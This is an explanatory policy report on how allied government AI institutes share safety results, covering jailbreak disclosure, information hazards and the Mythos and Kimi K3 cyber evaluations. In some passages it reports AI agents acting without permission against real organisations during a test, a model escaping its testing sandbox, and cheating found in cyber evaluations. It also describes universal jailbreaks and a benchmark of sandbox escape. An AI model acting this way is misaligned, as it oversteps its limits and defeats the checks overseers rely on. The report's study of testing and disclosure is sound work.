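# Sharing safety results among allied governments' AI institutes

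## The institutes and the question of who may see their results

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each set one up in late 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. Most of these bodies have "safety" or "security" in their names. Their researchers and engineers produce safety results, meaning anything an institute learns that helps make AI safer. These results include methods for testing models, findings about particular models, weaknesses in a model's defences, remedies, and reports of incidents.

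Institutes publish some of their results, give some only to the company that built the model, and share others only with allied governments. A restricted circle is a fixed set of governments or bodies that share results with one another but not with the public. Supporters argue that such a circle can have the safety benefits of openness while slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### What the institutes test, and when

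An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. To measure an ability, testers give a model tasks of graded difficulty and count how often it succeeds. The British institute (UK AISI) did this for two years before it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. Models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks less than 9 per cent of the time in 2023 and about half the time in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

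To test safeguards, specialists called red-teamers play the attacker and try to get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round the model's safety rules. The institute's red-teamers took minutes to find one on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, which the department described as a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

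Evaluations are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model may fail a task when its testers do not know how to draw the ability out. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the problem of underestimating models on the research agenda and ruled out ever designating a system as "safe". AI agents are harder still to evaluate because they carry out long series of steps without a human prompt. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, gave the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake on the way, which a tester will miss without looking at the entire set of steps. A full evaluation can therefore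 contain far more than a score, such as a record of each step the agent took.

Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its developer releases it. A British government spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model of the American developer OpenAI, shortly before its release in September 2026. When testers find a vulnerability at this stage, the developer can fix it before any attacker has the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

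Timing matters most if the developer means to publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recover them. Published weights, theft, and careless accounts of how testers got a model to do something dangerous can all lead to capability diffusion, the spread of the knowledge or means to build or use powerful AI to people who lacked them. The AI Security Institute has tried to measure the pace of diffusion for cyber capabilities. It found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. The lag in biology or chemistry could be quite different.

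### Why governments began testing in 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 surprised ministers. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the founding paper. At the time, companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, without a common standard, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that companies do not have. To judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester must know which steps are hard and which are already in textbooks. According to the founding paper, only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, because these require sensitive knowledge.

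*National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, attributed the new bodies to the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to steer it well, and it is hard to change by the time those effects are clear. Britain, the United States and Singapore all responded by setting up bodies to gather evidence early. Testing also appealed to governments because they could start without first passing a law, and the British institute still works without one.

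### The British institute

UK AISI began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute, and on 2 November the government published the institute's functions. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the change was meant to give the taskforce a more permanent structure.

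On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to be doing. He also said that its work would not change. Its remit did narrow, at least on paper. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to evaluate, but in 2025 the department ruled out a focus on bias.

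The institute is not a regulator, and it has no say over whether a company releases a model and no legal power to make a company hand one over. It tests under voluntary agreements with the main developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could make the arrangement more secure. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, and the testers waited 17 days to regain access. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said afterwards in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

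The institute belonged to the science and technology department until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and dissolved the department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister, and its chair has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The AI Safety Institute counted two dozen researchers in an early account of its work, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Ministers promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, but AFP's *Britain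 pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not say how many years the money must cover.

### The American centre

The American body, here called the US centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden created through an executive order in 2023 to lead the country's work on AI safety and trust. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, he justified the change by saying that officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that innovators should no longer have to work within such limits.

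The third name came after President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", on the ground that the older term now understated what the technology can do. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the new term is awkward because researchers reserve it for an AI that outperforms humans at every mental task. By 12 October the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

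Throughout, the US centre has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also rests on voluntary agreements with developers. It leads unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, chiefly in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems. None of its six listed tasks is to share results with allies. The task that directly concerns foreign governments is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. UK AISI, by contrast, includes "collaborating and sharing findings with allies" in its description of its mission. The two bodies do test models together.

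The institutes are also very unequal in size. The US centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press, which would put the British figure near $80 million. Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI for fiscal 2026, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Since the spring of 2026 the centre has hired and lost two directors, and the head of NIST is filling in. Its staff have stopped publishing their reports on how safely particular models perform, though they still issue guidance, such as the ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing that ExecutiveGov describes, which the centre wrote with two federal security agencies. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre now answer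 informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already reported a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior people there.

The institute in London has the larger testing staff, but most of the companies whose models it most needs to test are American. Any group the two governments form to share results will have this imbalance.

### Publish, keep or share

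Red-teamers at UK AISI might find a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models. If the institute published the method, every developer could check its own products for the flaw, outside researchers could repeat the attack and correct the institute's mistakes, and countries without an institute could benefit from the work. But anyone who wants a model's help with a weapon or a break-in could use the method too. Keeping it secret would avoid helping attackers, but developers would go on selling models with a flaw they don't know about, and nobody outside the institute could check its findings.

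Sharing among allies lies between these. Institutes in several countries could rerun the attack, debate what it means and warn the companies they deal with, without making the method public. The UK–Australia agreement of May 2026 works roughly this way. Under it, the two countries' institutes exchange information on the capabilities of the most advanced models, share research findings and may lend each other staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. After UK AISI showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, many countries asked to learn from the work, the then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

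British ministers have wanted both openness and discretion from the beginning. In the founding paper they promised that the institute would make its work available to the world, and that it would share the outcomes of evaluations with other countries where this could happen "safely, securely and appropriately". That condition leaves a great deal to judgment, and much depends on what the result contains. A working jailbreak would help an attacker, but a general warning would not. On 29 November 2026, for example, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Downing Street published the letter the next day, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

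Sharing results among allied institutes is better than publishing them or keeping them secret only if a few governments can do most of the checking that the whole world would otherwise do, and then keep the results to themselves. It also matters how soon outsiders would find the same results on their own. If models with published weights really trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking, keeping a model's hacking abilities secret may not help for very long.

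### Chronology, November 2023 to November 2026

- **2 November 2023:** Britain publishes the functions of its AI Safety Institute; the United States sets up its own institute that autumn.
- **April 2024:** The British and American governments sign a memorandum on testing models together.
- **November 2024:** Ten institutes and offices launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- **14 February 2025:** The British body becomes the AI Security Institute.
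- **3 June 2025:** The American body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **December 2025:** The network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- **25 May 2026:** The British and Australian institutes agree to share information and research findings.
- **June 2026:** Washington temporarily bars foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as ITPro reports.
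- **September 2026:** Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing; the White House asks developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.
- **12 October 2026:** Narayan announces that UK AISI again has access to the latest models before release.
- **15 November 2026:** The State Department announces a ten-country declaration on protecting AI supply chains, in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).
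- **30 November 2026:** Burnham offers UK AISI's expertise to other countries, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

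## Kinds of safety result, and what each would teach a developer or an attacker

Most of what an AI institute learns lies somewhere between a working jailbreak and a general warning, and some of it is much safer to share than the rest. The usual term for the danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

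A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, for an AI institute, the exact text of a jailbreak. An idea hazard lies in a general idea from which someone with the right training can work out the details. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many well-known ideas is dangerous. Bostrom also separated hazards by who benefits. Information creates an enemy hazard if it strengthens someone who means harm, and a competitiveness hazard if it strengthens a competitor, who may mean no harm.

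Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. An institute would invite that inference if it published results for most models but nothing about one.

### Six kinds of result

Testers use test methods and software to evaluate models. UK AISI released its testing platform, Inspect, as free software in April 2024, and has since added tools for following an agent's work through long transcripts and for deciding when a test has run long enough. Test questions and environments are the content of a test, such as a set of biology problems or an imitation office network. A capability finding describes what a particular model managed to do, and a safeguard weakness is a way to get past the model's refusals.

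Remedies and alignment techniques change a model or its surroundings so that it behaves better. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on filtering the training data of protein models with published weights. It found that the filtering worked and was selective, but further training might undo it. Incident and threat reports describe what went wrong in practice. UK AISI wrote one about itself in 2026, after agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

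| Kind of result | Who gains safety from it | What a rival developer gains | What an attacker gains | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and software | Institutes, developers and academics who want comparable tests | Ways to get more work out of a model | Little, apart from the same ways | Slowly, over years if someone maintains it |
| Test questions and environments | Testers who want to repeat a result | Problems to train on | A practice ground, and sometimes a list of the hard steps | In months or a few years; at once if models train on them |
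| Findings about what a model can do | Governments and likely targets, who can prepare | A goal to aim for | A reason to try, and a choice of model | In weeks or months |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | The developer, and others whose models share the flaw | A flaw to look for at home | A way in | When the developer fixes it; never for downloaded copies of a model |
| Remedies and alignment techniques | Developers who adopt them, and their users | A safer product, and sometimes a more useful one | A defence to study and work around | When attackers adapt; general techniques can last years |
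| Incident or threat reports | Anyone who runs similar systems | A view of other people's precautions | Methods that worked, and gaps still open | Details in weeks; the lesson lasts longer |

An institute can't decide whether to publish a safety result based only on what kind of result it is. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks, but in March 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the sealed environments in which testers run them. In February 2026 it described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, even though weaknesses in safeguards are the results one would most expect a government to withhold.

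An institute can publish a lot about AI capabilities once it has removed the most useful details. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems without naming a model or a company. In one study, people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they used advanced AI models rather than only the internet. Biosecurity officials can act on that number. A would-be attacker learns that a chatbot is worth trying, which is an attention hazard, but doesn't get the protocol or the name of the best model.

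UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It did not name the systems, so customers cannot choose the better-defended ones and nobody can press the developers of the weaker ones to improve. If the names were shared only among allied governments, those governments could use them when buying AI systems, but private companies could not.

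### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Bostrom catalogued hazards and left others to weigh the harms against the benefits. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it increases it. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public.

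OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build models like GPT-2 anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that arguments that hold for software flaws may not apply to AI.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and, if not, whether they could use it. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it themselves. The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it can be spread. They argue that researchers should not excuse publishing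 a result by saying that someone else would soon publish it, and should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

By this reasoning, software flaws are good candidates for disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers can also find these flaws on their own more easily than they could make a scientific discovery, so keeping them secret protects users less. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

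Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be more like the locks. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. That fraud works because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that. Software that detects fakes is of limited help, since a forger can run fakes through the detector and keep those that pass. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They counted only effects on security, so research that harms security on balance may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

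Their argument is mainly about harm that people do with AI. The comparison with software is much closer for the flaws in AI systems that an institute's red-teamers look for. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every customer at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reports and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

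In 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also suggested that bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, could help with AI safeguards as they do with ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Other researchers think existing processes for reporting security flaws won't work for AI. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt them are "doomed to fail", partly because it is unclear who owns a vulnerability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model's behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed, so its flaws are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. A developer may therefore block the attacks it knows about without removing their cause.

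Some flaws also occur in several companies' models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard report that would help developers spot these. It would explain how to reproduce the flaw and measure how often the bad output appears. If an institute tells only one developer about a shared flaw, the other developers' customers stay exposed, but each additional developer it tells increases the risk that the method for reproducing it will leak.

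UK AISI's tests give some reason to doubt that publicizing a vulnerability leads developers to fix it. The universal jailbreak that its red-teamers developed in minutes relied on a vulnerability that was already public. Fixing a model is nearly impossible once its weights are published, and a universal jailbreak, like the master-key method, is very hard to withdraw once people know it.

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that skilled people could rebuild a program from the paper describing it, so releasing the code mainly helped less skilled people. Progress in AI has also weakened this reasoning, because coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, may now do the rebuilding. Hans and Bilionis (2026) report replications of this kind in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity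 Risk Landscape* that such agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools. If so, the Goldilocks zone now includes people with less skill, and an institute that describes a dangerous method gets less protection from leaving out the code than it would have in 2020.

### When safety work makes a model more capable

A safety result can help a rival developer even if no attacker sees it. Training from human feedback is the best-known example. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the method in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system practised until it scored well with that model.

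Training with human feedback was meant to make AI do what people want, and people will pay for AI that does. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model. Raters preferred answers from a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT.

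Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF research did more harm than good, and they can't test what would have happened without it. Christiano's 2023 essay defending the work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argues that it had little effect on the pace of AI, and that holding it back would have left people underestimating language models for longer and then catching up more abruptly. His critics think the method made chatbots good enough to sell, which drew money into the race to build stronger models.

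They also disagree about how common such gains are. Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with general capability, so a developer could improve them just by building a stronger model. UK AISI's figures on safeguards show a weaker link. In a public competition to attack AI agents, more capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. UK AISI attributed the differences in safeguards mostly to developers' effort.

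The disagreement is partly about which work counts as safety research. Techniques that make a model follow instructions better also make it more useful, so they would help a rival. A filter that stops a model from answering questions about pathogens would do little for a rival except make its product safer. If a restricted group kept every remedy secret for fear of helping competitors, it would withhold many that could hardly help them.

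UK AISI's research has made models better at tasks that concern it, such as hacking. To avoid underestimating what models can do, its staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, which is the instructions, tools and software around the model. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25 per cent success rate, UK AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) as an unimproved one. UK AISI published the size of the gain and named the parts that its staff had changed, but the scaffold itself would be much more useful to an attacker.

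In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, UK AISI trained models specifically to change people's political opinions. With this training, small models that anyone can download rivalled larger and more expensive ones. Governments can learn from this result that persuasive AI will not stay limited to a few large companies, and propagandists can learn that they do not need the largest models.

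### The Mythos Preview tests

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

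UK AISI published these headline figures, which created an idea hazard by showing attackers that a model with access to a small, weakly defended network can take it over without human help. The figures also gave defenders a reason to install updates, restrict access and keep proper logs, as UK AISI urged. UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

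The April post also has a chart of how many steps each model completed as it used more tokens. Progress continued up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A rival developer or an attacker could learn from this to let the model they already have use more tokens.

Outsiders have found it hard to judge the model from figures like these. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered the public evidence after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

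They would learn more from the record of each run than from UK AISI's two posts, which give averages and the spread between the best and worst runs but no transcripts. A transcript can change how a score should be interpreted. In April, Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. UK AISI knew that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about the industrial part, but someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. Testers also need transcripts to catch cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

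A full transcript of a successful run is a worked example of a network break-in. An attacker could study which steps succeeded and which wasted time, and a developer could train its own model on the successful ones. Researchers can sometimes work without the full transcript. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from runs on "The Last Ones" to study how success grows with the number of tokens. It groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and uses the point at which each run reached each one. This data would be of little use to an attacker without the commands the model typed.

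The test environment is the simulated network itself. UK AISI described it in a paper but did not offer a copy in either of its two posts on Mythos Preview. An outsider learns from the description that the attack involves finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine, which any textbook on the subject would explain. With a working copy, a developer could train a model on the network thousands of times with automatic scoring, and an attacker could rehearse without risk of arrest.

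Another institute could use a copy to check UK AISI's results, which are uncertain because they rest on only ten attempts. If the April and May versions were equally good, the May version would still come out ahead by this much or more in nearly one comparison in five, by chance. The case for real improvement is stronger because the May version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

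Findings like these go out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. On its set of shorter tasks, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit models succeed so often that it cannot calculate the length of task they can handle. It is now building harder networks with active defences. Once the best models routinely finish "The Last Ones", testers will no longer be able to use it to determine which of them is strongest, but somebody with a weaker model could still use it for practice.

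## What openness does for safety, and how much of it a restricted circle can supply

The argument for sharing safety results only among allies has five premises:

1. Safety results reduce risk when competent people outside the institute that produced them have them.
2. A limited number of readers supplies most of that gain.
3. Those readers keep the results from people who would misuse them.
4. This delays such people by a useful length of time.
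5. Members go on sharing when their interests diverge.

Each of these premises can be partly true. A restricted circle that supplied half the benefit of publication would be worthwhile if it kept a dangerous method from attackers for two years, but not if they worked it out themselves in two weeks. The delay depends on leaks and independent discovery, and continued sharing depends on who controls the information and how allies behave in a dispute. The first two premises concern what readers do with a result and how many readers that work requires.

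### Readers who can act

Developers publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A listing means that the finding reached the people best placed to fix the flaw, though it doesn't prove that they fixed it.

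Neither card lists a vulnerability found by the US centre. The centre's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to take it offline in June 2026. But no law requires other officials to listen to them, and Transformer reports that their evaluations had little influence on the decision.

The first premise therefore holds for readers who can fix a problem or persuade someone else to. An allied institute usually has to persuade, because it can warn its own ministers and the developers that cooperate with it but can't change a model itself.

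### Finding errors

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American research firm, said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had escaped from a cyber security testing environment that UK AISI had developed and reached information outside it. The firm warned that other strong reasoning models could probably escape the same way, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. A fault like this can endanger outsiders, and it can also spoil test results, because a model that gets out may get its score by looking up answers. Frontier Security found the fault because it had access to the environment and could run it.

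A small circle of institutes could be about as likely to find an error as a much larger group of outsiders. Suppose ten skilled institutes read a result that contains one error, and each has a 20 per cent chance of spotting it. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent, so at least one finds it about 89 per cent of the time. If a hundred outsiders with less skill or less time read the result instead, and each has a 2 per cent chance of spotting the error, at least one finds it about 87 per cent of the time.

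These invented numbers illustrate how the second premise could be true. Ten good readers can do as much as a hundred ordinary ones, and using both groups raises the chance only from 89 to 99 per cent.

The calculation assumes that all ten institutes look for errors. Only three may have staff to spare, which is a real possibility in a group where the American member has a small budget and no permanent director. In that case, the chance falls to 49 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the institutes' chances are independent, but institutes that use the same tools and start from the same assumptions will tend to miss the same errors.

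Suppose that half of all errors lie in a tool that every institute uses and none thinks to question. If each institute still finds 20 per cent of all errors, it must find 40 per cent of those outside the tool. Together, the ten institutes will find nearly all the errors outside the tool and none of those inside it, so their combined chance of finding a given error drops from 89 per cent to 50.

The institutes do share tools. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rests mainly on two tests. One is "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview. The other is ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, in which a model tries to build working attacks from known flaws in the software that runs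 web pages in the Chrome browser. Two governments issued the assessment, but they relied on the same tests, so a fault in either test would have misled both.

The wider network has also agreed on practices for automated evaluations, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* explains. Common methods are useful because they let institutes compare their results, but they also make it more likely that the institutes will all make the same mistakes.

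Outsiders don't solve this problem if they use the same tools, and many do because UK AISI gives its testing software away. If a hundred outsiders share the institutes' blind spot, they have about a 49 per cent chance of finding the error. Outsiders help most when they use different methods. If each outsider's 2 per cent chance of finding an error also applies to errors inside the shared tool, adding the outsiders to the ten institutes raises the chance of finding an error from 50 per cent to 93 per cent.

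In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in a programme run by NIST, the US centre's parent agency. They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Some got Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, a weakness that testers working only in English would have missed. The researchers also reportedly found that some categories in NIST's framework for such tests were too vague to use.

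Institutes from ten places would bring some of this variety, including in languages, but they are less likely than outsiders to question a framework they wrote together. They could probably catch most of the errors in carrying out a test that the public would catch. They would be much worse at catching errors in the test's design, which are more serious because they affect every result the test produces.

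### Replication, adoption and later work

Replicating a result means running the test again, which often requires more than the published report contains. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a test run on a simulated network, in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so ten more attempts by another group would be useful. An allied institute could make them if it had a copy of the network, but a university that had only the assessment could not.

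Institutes can also test versions of models that outsiders cannot access. For the comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. An academic who repeated the test on the public versions, which have those safeguards on, would be measuring the effect of refusals as well as ability. For closed models, a restricted circle may therefore be better able than the public to replicate results.

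Models with published weights are different because anyone with enough computing power can test them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US centre, found that this Chinese model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. That gap fits UK AISI's own estimate of the lag, but how strongly the two findings support each other depends on whether the institutes used the same tasks. Readers can start checking the US result with the report's appendices on its methods and evaluations.

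Repeating a test reveals flukes and careless work, but to find a fault in the test itself, a second institute has to build its own. That costs more, and members of a restricted circle have less reason to pay for it when they can borrow each other's tests.

Of the benefits of openness, adoption by developers depends least on publication. If UK AISI finds a way past a company's safeguards, it can tell the company, and a few institutes can reach all the large developers this way. But they cannot reach everyone who adapts a downloaded model or runs a network that someone might attack with one. The two institutes released their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. They concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, once someone had given it a target and a way in. The owners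 of such networks most needed to know this, and there are far too many of them to warn privately.

A restricted circle falls furthest short of openness in helping researchers build on earlier work. The institutes depend on research that other people published. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single score, from ExploitBench, which came from Carnegie Mellon University. If the university had shared ExploitBench with only a few chosen partners, the institutes might not have been among them. Ten institutes can build on one another's work, but nobody knows in advance which graduate student or small company will improve a method, so nobody can choose the right recipients. Restricting a working jailbreak does less harm to research than restricting a way of measuring jailbreaks, because other researchers have few uses for the jailbreak.

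### What governments disclose in confidence

An institute might share far more results with its allies than it would publish, though these comparisons assume it would share the same ones. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often know that someone is breaking an international rule but say nothing, because speaking up would expose a spy, the quality of a satellite's cameras or a company's trade secrets. They call this a disclosure dilemma. If an international organisation can keep such information secret, governments will tell it things they would never publish, and the organisation can enforce its rules better. Carnegie and Carson test the idea on nuclear weapons, trade, war crimes and foreign investment, using statistics, interviews and archives.

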